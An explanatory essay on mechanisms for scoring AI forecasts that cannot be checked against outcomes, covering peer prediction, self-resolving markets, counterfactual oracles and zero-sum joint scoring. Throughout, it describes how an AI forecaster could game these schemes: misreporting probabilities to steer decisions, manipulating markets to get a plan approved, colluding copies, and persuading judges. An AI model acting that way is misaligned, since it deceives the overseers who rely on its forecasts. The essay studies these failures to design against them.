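Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if something had been different. *Self-Resolving Information Markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) gives the example of whether Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 US election without Russian interference. The question may have a true answer, but nobody will ever observe it. A conditional bet about the future is easier to handle. People can bet that Clinton will lose if she runs again, and get their money back if she doesn't run.

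Conditional forecasts don't reliably measure causes, though. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine asking how many people will die of COVID-19 with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when deaths are high, so a forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives may still honestly predict more deaths with one. Karger and colleagues would instead ask about a mandate imposed immediately, with everything else unchanged. Policymakers want to know this, but most such policies will never take effect, so most of the forecasts can't be scored.

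No observation can settle a value judgement. An experiment can measure how often a drug causes a side effect, but not how long a delay is worth accepting to avoid it. Vague wording can also leave a question unsettled, since two people can agree on every fact about a plan and still disagree about whether it is "safe". Adding a date and a source for the answer makes the wording precise but slightly changes the question.

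Other questions have answers that cost too much to find. Specialists could spend a month examining one research plan, but not a thousand.

### Paying for a random sample of answers

When the only obstacle is cost, the developer can check a few answers chosen at random. Suppose the AI forecasts whether each of 1,000 plans has a serious flaw. The developer picks 20 plans at random and pays specialists $50,000 to examine each one. This costs $1 million, whereas examining all 1,000 would cost $50 million. The developer scores only those 20 forecasts.

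The AI's best forecast is the same as if specialists examined every plan. If a is the chance of an examination and S(q) is the score for stating q, the expected reward for stating q is a × E[S(q)]. Here a is 2% whatever the AI forecasts, so multiplying by a doesn't change which forecast has the highest expected reward.

This holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the chance that specialists examine the plan. Developers will be tempted to select the plans with the most alarming forecasts. But if they rarely select plans that the AI calls safe, an AI trained to minimise its Brier loss can avoid most of that loss by calling every plan safe. Developers can correct for this by dividing each score by the chance of examination that the forecast produced. A score then counts double if that chance was 50%, and 50 times as much if it was 2%.

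Rare checks also weaken the incentive to reason carefully. If careful reasoning improves a forecast's score by 0.05 and the chance of a check is 2%, the expected gain is only 0.001. A training penalty for long reasoning could easily outweigh that.

The specialists also need a way to find the answer without relying on the AI's reasons, such as running experiments. The AI can then be rewarded for an accurate forecast even if it can't justify it. If the specialists only read arguments, the AI is again predicting what a judge will conclude, although the judge is better informed. The drug company could check its counterfactuals the same way by running a few randomly chosen trials it had planned to cancel, but each trial of a drug with a 20% chance of success would lose $40 million on average.

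### Peer prediction

A developer can compare reports with one another even when no inquiry can settle the question. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards a report for how well it predicts someone else's report.

Suppose two reviewers each form an impression of whether a research plan is safe, and neither can explain it. Half of all plans are safe, and each reviewer's impression is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. They agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The developer converts the report "unsafe" into a 68% forecast that the other reviewer will also say "unsafe", and scores it logarithmically. The table shows the expected scores of a reviewer who thinks the plan is unsafe.

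| Report | If the other reviewer is honest | If the other always says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | −0.627 | −1.139 |
| "Safe" | −0.898 | −0.386 |

If one reviewer answers honestly, the other does best by answering honestly too, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if one reviewer always says "safe", the other does best by always saying it too. This is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and it gives both reviewers higher scores than honesty does, even though the developer learns nothing from their answers.

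The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 100 reviewers look at an unsafe plan, and 80 of them say it is unsafe. Those 80 predicted that 68% would say "unsafe", and the other 20 predicted 32%, so the geometric mean of the 100 predictions is 58.5%. Saying "unsafe" scores ln(0.80/0.585) = 0.31, and the same calculation gives −0.62 for "safe". Honest answers score better because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. A minority answer can also score well. If only 30 reviewers had said "unsafe" but the predicted share had been 15%, that answer would have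 scored ln 2, or 0.69.

If all 100 reviewers say "safe" and predict that everyone will, the answer scores ln(1/1) = 0, compared with an average of 0.13 when they are honest. The empty report no longer scores higher than honest answers, but the developer can't tell from the scores whether the reviewers agreed because the plan was obviously safe or because they had stopped examining it.

#### Peer prediction between language models

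Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely each answer is. An answer's score is the amount by which reading it improves the weaker model's prediction of another model's answer:

ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer).

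In the example with two reviewers, honest reports score 0.066 on average. If the reviewers always say "safe" and the predictor has learned to expect this, they score zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the models share the same prior beliefs, no equilibrium gives them a higher score than the honest one. The proof also assumes that the predictor reports accurate probabilities. A predictor that still expected half the reports to be "unsafe" would give an automatic "safe" report a score of ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31.

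Peer-prediction training restored most of the lost truthfulness in an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to deceive, even with an untrained predictor of 0.135 billion parameters. A language model that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

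Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed answer helps predict poorly informed ones, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes. An answer that includes its reasoning can show where those mistakes are likely, but a bare "20%" conveys much less. The method therefore seems best suited to models that have the answer and could explain it but have learned not to.

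### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues propose a simpler method for people with good forecasting records. The organiser divides them into two teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

They illustrate the risk with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Saying zero takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three agree, agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and the prize is large enough to justify the effort, the only equilibrium is 500 million.

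Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that the other team lacks, such as a relevant article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

This remedy works for articles but not for hunches. If the AI expects the other team to forecast 50% for the drug, its best forecast is also 50%, even if its own estimate is 20%. If the other team is made up of models trained on similar records, which also arrive at 20%, its best forecast is 20%, and nobody has to explain the figure. Reciprocal scoring can therefore elicit knowledge that both teams have without requiring an argument for it, but it can't elicit knowledge that only one model has.

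#### How well it worked

Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about events a few weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. One group competed on accuracy, another competed on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group was entered in a lottery. The table gives median errors relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so more negative numbers are better.

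| How the group could win | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For the central forecasts, predicting the superforecasters worked as well as predicting the outcomes, but it worked slightly worse when people also had to state how uncertain they were (p = 0.03). The superforecasters were themselves competing on accuracy, so the method still depended on outcomes. The experiment doesn't show what happens when two groups have only each other to predict.

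A second study came closer to that. Two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted each other's estimates of how many American deaths various pandemic policies would prevent. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues considered the policy ranking sensible in hindsight. Nobody can score the ranking, though, because most of the policies were hypothetical. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes extending reciprocal scoring to matters of judgement, such as how insightful an explanation is.

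### Self-resolving markets

A self-resolving market also pays people according to one another's reports, but it makes them report in turn, so that later reporters know more. Srinivasan and colleagues first released their design in 2023 and published it in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Reporters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, has some private evidence, and states a probability.
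2. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability α.
3. The last report becomes the reference, which stands in for the outcome.
4. The last k reporters receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives a payment for how much their report improved on the previous one, measured against the reference.

If the reference is r, a reporter who moves the probability from p to q receives

b × [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

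This is a market scoring rule that averages the payments for "yes" and "no" according to the reference. The average score of q on its own is the negative cross-entropy between r and q, and for any fixed r it is highest when q equals r.

#### An example with a stopping chance of 0.1

Suppose α is 0.1, k is 6 and b is $100. Markets then last ten reports on average, and each reporter has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of being among the last six and receiving the flat fee. The question is whether the drug would pass its trial, and the market starts at 50%. Each reporter has a piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, so each piece multiplies or divides the odds by four. In this example, the market ends after nine reports.

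| Reporter | Private evidence | Stated probability | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Against the drug | 20% | $19.27 |
| 2 | For the drug | 50% | −$19.27 |
| 3 | Against the drug | 20% | $19.27 |
| 4 to 9 | Three for, three against | 20% at the end | Flat fee |

The second reporter was honest but lost money because the later evidence happened to go the other way. At the time of the report, this person expected to gain about $22 if it was scored.

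#### Why later reporters matter

Srinivasan and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when too few reports follow. A market starts at 50%, and the first reporter's evidence will put the probability at either 49% or 99%. The second and last reporter knows almost nothing more. If the first reporter honestly says 49%, the second says about the same, and the first gets a cross-entropy score of −0.693. If the first reporter falsely says 99%, the second believes and repeats it, and the first's score rises to −0.055, because agreement on a near-certain probability scores higher than agreement on an uncertain one.

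Keeping the report secret from the second reporter would create a different problem, because the first reporter would shift the forecast towards what someone without that evidence would believe.

Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by keeping at least k − 1 other reports between any scored report and the reference. Each reporter adds new evidence, so a lie has less and less effect on the final report. For evidence that is right 80% of the time, their formula gives a k of 6, the value in the example. Finer distinctions need more reports, because a small exaggeration is harder to deter. With the other quantities in the formula unchanged, k would be 36 if the two most similar pieces of evidence a reporter could have differed by only about 10% in their effect on the odds. With α still at 0.1, 98% of reporters would then get the flat fee. To have about ten scored reporters in an average market,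 the designer would have to lower α to about 0.02.

#### What the theorem assumes

With a large enough k, honest reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This means that nobody expects to gain by lying at any point, given that everyone else is honest and believes the earlier reports. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Reporters are rational, care only about their expected payment, and know this about one another.
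- They start from the same prior beliefs, including beliefs about how each person's evidence relates to the truth.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different probabilities, so others can work out the evidence from the report.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's evidence says nothing about another's.
- Nobody's evidence is extremely strong or almost worthless.

Under these assumptions, the AI can share a hunch without defending it. The others know how reliable its forecasts are, so they take its 20% into account even without reasons, and the reference reflects it. This is an advantage over using a judge who wants reasons. But the others, like a judge who trusts the AI's record, would normally learn how reliable the AI is from questions that did resolve.

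Dishonest reporting can also be an equilibrium. If all reporters expect the others to say 90% whatever their evidence, each does best by saying 90%. The first scored reporter earns $37 for moving the market from 50% to 90%, and later ones earn nothing for repeating it. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this makes the equilibrium unattractive, since reporters in the honest equilibrium expect to earn something. All the reporters could also swap "yes" and "no" without affecting their pay, but they would be unlikely to coordinate on this by accident.

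### When someone wants a particular answer

Whoever makes the last report helps set everyone else's pay. In a simpler kind of self-resolving market, which pays by the closing price, a manipulator can push the price wherever they like. In an ordinary market, other traders would profit by pushing it back, because they would eventually be paid according to the actual outcome. In the self-resolving market they can't count on that profit, and may do better by joining the manipulator. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a "bubble without a fundamental value".

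The random ending gives some protection, because a manipulator doesn't know which report will be last. If one reporter in ten is a manipulator and they arrive in random order, a manipulator has a 10% chance of setting the reference. The effect of an earlier lie shrinks as honest reports accumulate. In the drug example, reporting evidence for the drug instead of against it multiplies the odds by 16, which takes between three and four honest reports, on average, to offset. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest averaging several final reports, or ending the market with k reporters the organiser trusts.

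These measures limit the damage but don't remove the motive. The equilibrium result covers reporters who care only about their payment in the market. An AI that wants its developer to approve a plan has a reason to accept losses there. If several copies of it take part, the chance that one of them sets the reference rises in proportion to their number.

#### The urn experiment

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams thought traders might answer honestly even in the simpler kind of market. Traders want to coordinate, and the question is the only thing they all see, so they might coordinate by answering it.

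In a test of this, six people traded on the proportion of black balls in an urn. In each of ten rounds, three traded in an ordinary market, which paid according to the true proportion, and three in a self-resolving market, which paid according to its own closing price. Participants saw balls drawn from the urn and didn't know when trading would end. The average squared error was 0.033 in the ordinary markets and 0.012 in the self-resolving ones.

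That difference comes almost entirely from one round, in which the true proportion was 28%, the ordinary market closed at 72% and the self-resolving one closed at 24%. Without that round, the averages are 0.014 and 0.013. The instructions also described the closing price as the market's judgement of the probability, which may have encouraged participants to take the question at face value. So the experiment shows that a self-resolving market can work among a few people with no reason to cheat. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams didn't test manipulation, and suspected that the slightest sign of it might destroy the convention of answering honestly.

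*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a larger case, a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders based on the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so their accuracy isn't evidence of how people behave when they know that no result is coming.

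### Evidence markets

Hossain and colleagues try to base the market on evidence that people can inspect. Participants in their evidence market can submit evidence, a probability or both. Their main example is the question of which of several language models is best at a task, where a piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer.

The market uses a logarithmic market scoring rule in which the constant b, called liquidity, falls as good evidence accumulates. A participant who submits evidence that lowers b from b₁ to b₂, and changes the probability of the eventual answer from p to q, receives

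b₂ ln q − b₁ ln p.

If new evidence lowers b from $100 to $90 and the participant leaves the probability at 50%, the payment is $6.93 whichever answer wins, so contributing evidence carries no risk. At 20%, the expected payment is $5.00, because evidence is worth less when the market already gives one answer a fairly high probability.

Falling liquidity also reduces the reward for a forecast made without evidence. If b has fallen to $50, an AI that moves the market from 50% to 20% on a hunch earns half as much as it would have at the start. The starting value of b still limits how much the organiser can lose in total.

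#### Letting the evidence decide

If no outcome will ever arrive, the market ends after K pieces of evidence and draws the winning answer at random. Answers with more support have a better chance. For two answers supported by fractions θ₁ and θ₂ of the evidence, the chance that the first wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂)/τ)).

The constant τ controls how strongly the evidence influences the draw. If τ is too small, participants will profit by withholding evidence that hurts their bets. Suppose one participant holds 10 of the 100 pieces of evidence, and the organiser wants to guarantee that withholding them changes the chance of either answer by at most five percentage points. The theorem by Hossain and colleagues then requires a τ of at least 1.

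With τ at 1, an answer supported by 70% of the evidence wins only 60% of the time, and even unanimous evidence gives it a 73% chance. In a market on the drug, honest forecasts could therefore never go below 27%, so the AI that believes 20% would have to report a higher number. Hossain and colleagues accept that these forecasts are about how the market will resolve, not the event itself. They suggest that the organiser can ignore the draw and count the evidence directly.

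This reintroduces the limits of argument. An AI with only a hunch can still bet, but whether it wins depends on the evidence other participants submit. If the evidence on the drug is evenly split, the AI's best forecast is 50%, as it was when the market maker had to predict a judge whose mind couldn't be changed.

The method still needs a judge to reject false, irrelevant or repeated evidence. Hossain and colleagues give this job to a language model. They considered peer prediction, but the people checking the evidence might have bets of their own. Participants can challenge the model's decisions by staking money, which they lose if the challenge fails. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model is still a central point of failure.

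### When the reporters are copies of one model

All these methods treat agreement between reporters as a sign of truth. That is reasonable when their errors are independent, but a developer will often want to use copies of one model, or several models trained on much the same text.

Suppose ten copies start at even odds that the drug works, and all have read the same study, which doubles those odds. If each copy treats the earlier reports as new evidence, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%, from a single study. If the copies realise they have all read the same study, they stop at 2 to 1, but then the final reporter is no better informed than the first. In both cases the self-resolving market's assumption of independent evidence fails.

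Errors that only partly overlap also make a group of reporters much less informative. If the errors of ten reporters have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as informative as that of 1.8 independent reporters. Even a thousand such reporters are no more informative than two independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

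Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for models whose prior beliefs differ, but it requires a large group with beliefs drawn independently from the same population. The theorem requires about 1,500 participants and as many predictors if the models' beliefs differ moderately (by a factor of up to about 2.7 in the relevant probabilities) and the developer wants 95% confidence that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying on a question with four possible answers. Fewer may be enough in practice. But the training experiment used four clones of a single 8-billion-parameter model, and adding more clones would not have supplied the independent beliefs that the theorem requires.

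The experiment shows that peer prediction can restore honesty that deceptive training has suppressed. But peer prediction also rewards a model for repeating a mistake that all the copies share, because repeating it is the best way to predict the others. Suppose every other copy believes that the drug has an 80% chance, and one model has learned that the chance is 20%. In a self-resolving market that starts at 50% and ends at 80%, with b at $100, that model would earn $19 if it reported first and said 80%, but lose $64 if it said 20%.

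Developers can reduce the overlap by using models from different companies and giving each one different evidence. They can also add random checks, but these help little if peer scoring continues alongside them. Suppose a dissenting model believes the probability is 20% and the other copies report 80%. If specialists check 5% of questions and the rest are scored against the copies' answer, the dissenting model's best report under a proper scoring rule is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%. If unchecked questions earn a fixed score instead, its best report is 20%. In 2016, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved a similar result for human evaluators. Occasional checks combined with flat pay give stronger incentives, with fewer checks, than many peer-prediction schemes.

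## Preventing predictors from changing what they are scored on

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the result. An AI's forecast might change the event, or change the decision that determines whether anyone observes the event. The AI might also influence the judge or the record that settles the question.

### Forecasts that change the event

Suppose an AI forecasts whether a research project will meet its deadline, and managers read the forecast before they assign staff. Few people want to join a project that looks likely to fail, so a higher forecast brings in more help. If the AI states a probability x, the project's chance of meeting the deadline becomes 0.4 + 0.4x. Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the probability of the thing predicted.

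The only self-consistent forecast here, meaning one that is still correct after people have read it, is two thirds, the solution to x = 0.4 + 0.4x. But the AI gets a lower expected Brier loss by forecasting 100%.

| Stated probability | Chance of success it produces | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.400 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.222 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

If the AI forecasts x and the forecast makes the event's probability f, the expected loss is (x − f)² + f(1 − f). The second term, the event's uncertainty, is normally outside the forecaster's control. Here, forecasting 100% instead of two thirds raises the first term from 0 to 0.04 but lowers the second from 0.222 to 0.16, so the total loss falls. The logarithmic score reduces the problem because its penalty for confident forecasts that turn out wrong is much larger. Under that score, the AI's best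 forecast is about 82%, which gives the project a 73% chance.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that every strictly proper rule has this weakness. For each rule, there are situations where only one forecast is self-consistent but another forecast scores better. Such situations are typical. Near a self-consistent forecast p, the expected Brier loss changes at the rate f′(1 − 2p), where f′ is the strength of the forecast's influence on the event. This rate is zero only if the forecast has no influence or p is exactly 50%, so in almost every other case the AI can improve its expected score by reporting a slightly different probability.

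Under the Brier loss, the error in a yes-or-no forecast is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times its distance from 50%. For the project, the limit is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points, which is the size of the AI's error. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared errors) averaged 0.10.

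For yes-or-no questions, they found rules that make the error as small as the developer likes, if the developer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. These rules penalize misstatements very unevenly. To keep the error on the project down to one percentage point, their exponential rule would have to penalize a small misstatement around two thirds almost 800 times as heavily as one around one half. They proved that any rule with this guarantee must be similarly uneven, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the incentive to manipulate, in a model that includes audits.

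#### What the training method rewards

Whether a model learns to exploit its influence on outcomes depends on how the developer trains it. One safe method is to record outcomes and retrain the model to match them, as if its forecasts had not affected them. If the model starts by saying 50% and 60% of projects then succeed, the next version learns to say 60%. That raises the success rate to 64%, another round of retraining raises it to 65.6%, and the forecasts eventually settle at two thirds. Reinforcement learning on live forecasts is riskier, because the reward for saying 100% partly comes from the forecast's own effect on the success rate.

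Backtests avoid the problem during training because a new forecast can't change a past event. But Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that a model trained only on historical data might still use its forecasts to influence events once it can. This could happen if the model chooses forecasts by searching for the highest expected score.

Self-consistent forecasts can also do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Customers read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Under repeated retraining, the forecasts settle at 10% if they start below 60%, and at 90% if they start above it. The AI ends up accurate either way, but an arbitrary starting point largely determines whether the bank survives.

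Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, remove the reward for making events more predictable. They compare the forecast with the observed frequency in a group of similar events, and subtract the error that chance alone would produce. If the AI says 100% for 100 projects and 80 succeed, its penalty is

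(0.8 − 1)² − (0.8 × 0.2)/99 = 0.038.

An AI that says two thirds has an average penalty of zero. The method needs at least two events with the same underlying chance, so it can't score a forecast about a plan unlike any other.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can't influence people who never see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use this fact in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* to design the counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. After the AI submits a forecast, a random draw determines whether people see it. Usually they do, and the AI gets a reward of zero whatever the outcome. Occasionally the system hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast automatically with a proper scoring rule.

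The AI can earn a reward only when nobody reads its forecast, so it does best by predicting what would happen in that case and gains nothing from influencing readers. Like other methods that score forecasts against outcomes, this design can elicit knowledge that the AI has no argument for.

The drawback is that the published forecast predicts what would happen if nobody published it. Suppose half of all projects meet their deadlines when managers see no forecast. The AI then predicts 50%, managers read the forecast, and the chance rises to 60%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The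 network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

Forecasts of what would happen if nobody acted on them are useful as warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want the predictions to turn out false because someone acted on them. An overseer deciding whether to intervene can use a forecast that a plan has a 30% chance of causing an incident if nobody does.

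The event still has to take place when the forecast is hidden. In the drug example, the company would have to decide without the AI, so it would go by the base rate and run the trial. If trials of drugs with a 20% chance lose an average of $40 million and the system hides 5% of forecasts, hiding them costs an average of $2 million for every such drug.

The company also can't ask another AI for a replacement forecast. If the first AI expected that, it would predict a world in which people had read the second AI's answer. Such requests would be hard to prevent if many people in the company used copies of the same model.

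*AI safety via market making* suggests in a footnote that a myopic market maker could predict well while behaving like a counterfactual oracle, ignoring the effect of its own output. A developer might then not need to hide anything, but someone would have to verify that the market maker really did ignore that effect.

### Forecasts that change the decision

Many forecasts influence events only through someone's decision. Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can be right, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care, which lowers the chance to 20%, and a forecast of 20% leads to no extra care, which leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which results in no extra care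 and the most deaths.

The hospital can instead ask for a separate forecast for each option, here 20% with extra care and 90% without it. Boeken and colleagues proved that correct conditional forecasts always exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. But the hospital observes only the outcome of the option it chooses, so the AI has a reason to influence that choice.

The drug company has the same problem, because it cancels the trial if the AI forecasts 20%. If the developer gives cancelled trials a Brier loss of zero, the AI can avoid all loss by giving every drug a chance below one third. Suppose the developer instead rewards the AI for its improvement over a forecast of 50%, and gives no reward when there is no trial. An AI whose true estimate is 20% then gets nothing for reporting it. If it reports 34%, the company runs the trial, and the AI's expected reward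 is 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.07, while the company expects to lose $40 million.

#### Decision markets

In a decision market, people bet on what would follow from each option, and the decision maker uses the prices to choose. Robin Hanson proposed these markets in 1999 and suggested cancelling all bets on the options that were not chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could exploit this rule.

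In one example, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever the market considers more likely to make a profit. The market puts solar at two thirds and wind at 40%. The last trader knows that solar's chance is really one third and agrees with the market about wind. If the trader corrects only the solar price, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind price was already right. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The trader gets paid for correcting the solar price, and the company makes the worse investment.

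A single forecaster has a similar incentive, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. Suppose option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has 25%. If the AI reports both honestly, the decision maker chooses A, and the AI expects a Brier loss of 0.25. If the AI instead says A has a 20% chance and reports B honestly, the decision maker chooses B. The false forecast for A is never scored because A isn't tried, and the AI's expected loss falls to 0.19 because B's result is easier to predict.

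Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule fixes this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always picks the option that looks best. Boeken and colleagues later proved a broader result for decision makers who may respond to forecasts in any way. Under ordinary proper rules, even the forecast for the chosen option can be dishonest.

#### Acting at random

Chen and colleagues propose giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by that chance. Developers can make a similar correction when checks depend on the forecast. If the company still runs 5% of the trials that a low forecast would otherwise cancel, the developer multiplies the AI's scores on those trials by 20. The AI's expected score is then the same as if the company always ran the trial, so the AI gains nothing by changing the decision. Chen and colleagues proved that decision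 markets can't guarantee strict honesty unless every option has a positive probability of being chosen.

Running a trial at random costs the drug company money, but some options are too dangerous to try at random. Suppose an AI estimates that a plan has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the overseer goes ahead with such plans 1% of the time to keep the AI's forecasts honest. Each decision carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which adds up to nearly 10% over a hundred decisions. Hudson doubts that people could commit to taking very bad actions at random. If the AI predicts that the overseer won't take them, it has no incentive to forecast their outcomes honestly.

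*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that making the probability small also makes rewards vary greatly and exposes the decision maker to large losses in the worst case. The paper proposes scoring forecasts against observable proxies for each option's consequences, so the decision maker can always choose the option that looks best. The usefulness of the forecasts then depends on the quality of the proxies.

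Another solution is to pay the AI according to how well the decision turns out, for example by giving it a share of the drug company's profit or loss from each trial. An AI whose true estimate is 20% would then do better if the company cancelled, so it would give a forecast below one third. But it would do equally well by saying 5% or 30%, so the company would learn which decision to make without learning the probability. Boeken and colleagues show how to add a small proper score that also makes the forecast for the chosen option honest. The overseer still has to put a value on every outcome, which is much harder for safety questions than for a drug company's profits.

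### Making predictors compete

Hudson's joint scoring rules use at least two predictors and don't require random actions or a value for every outcome. Each predictor forecasts the result of each option. Once the result of the chosen option is known, each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the final scores always add up to zero. If one predictor steers the decision maker towards an easy-to-predict option, the others' original scores rise just as much as its own, so it gains nothing from steering.

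The decision maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version, they take the most favourable forecast for each option and choose the option with the best one. Consider two predictors and the earlier options, where A has a 50% chance of success and B has 25%:

- If both predictors are honest, the decision maker chooses A and both score zero.
- If one lies and says 20% for A, the decision maker still chooses A because the other predictor says 50%. The liar expects to lose 0.3², or 0.09.
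- If both say 20% for A, the decision maker chooses B and both score zero. But either predictor could switch to 50%, get A chosen and expect to gain 0.09, so the shared lie isn't stable.
- If both say 60% for B, the decision maker chooses B. Either predictor could switch to the honest 25% while the other's forecast keeps B in the lead, and expect to gain 0.35², or about 0.12.

Hudson's theorem applies to two or more predictors. Honesty is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision maker chooses the option they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and the predictors report honestly about that option. Hudson also proved that only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee this while treating all outcomes alike.

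Forecasts for the options not chosen can still be wrong, although another predictor can exploit very large errors. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for more options can randomise among the ones they find acceptable, leaving out any that look catastrophic. The method also works with long lists of options. The decision maker can split the list in half, ask which half contains the better option and repeat with that half. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

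#### When one predictor knows more

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. This is a serious limitation for unargued knowledge, which one model may have and another may lack. Suppose the company averages two forecasts for the drug, which Hudson also allows when there are two predictors. One AI believes the probability is 20% and expects the other to say 45%. If it honestly says 20%, the average is 32.5%, the company cancels the trial and both score zero. If it says 22%, the average is 33.5% and the company runs the trial. The better-informed AI then expects to gain 0.25² − 0.02², or about 0.06. It gains from its rival's ignorance by changing the decision, and the company's expected loss is $40 million.

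Using two copies of one model makes their information more similar and makes them more likely to share other goals. The copies can't both gain points under a zero-sum rule, but if a plan serves another goal they share, the scores don't stop them from recommending it together.

Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually chose the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately trained the models with credit for their influence on the decision. With ordinary scoring, the models became better at predicting whichever action the decision maker took, but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving.

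In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Zero-sum training between slightly different versions of a model reduced the manipulation faster and further than training that only removed the reward for manipulating. Hudson suggests that the more accurate version had an incentive to get neglected actions chosen. The experiments are too simple to show how large language models would behave, but they test the method on models with a strong incentive to manipulate.

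### Persuading the judge

When the developer scores forecasts against a judge's final belief, the AI can improve its score by changing that belief. AI systems are now very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

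The results make it risky to assume that a judge will resist a bad argument, though they don't show how often a persuasive AI would lead a judge to a false conclusion. In market making, the adversary has an incentive not only to release evidence slowly but also to use any persuasive technique that works on the judge. If one of these techniques reliably misleads the judge, the market maker will learn to predict the judge's mistaken belief.

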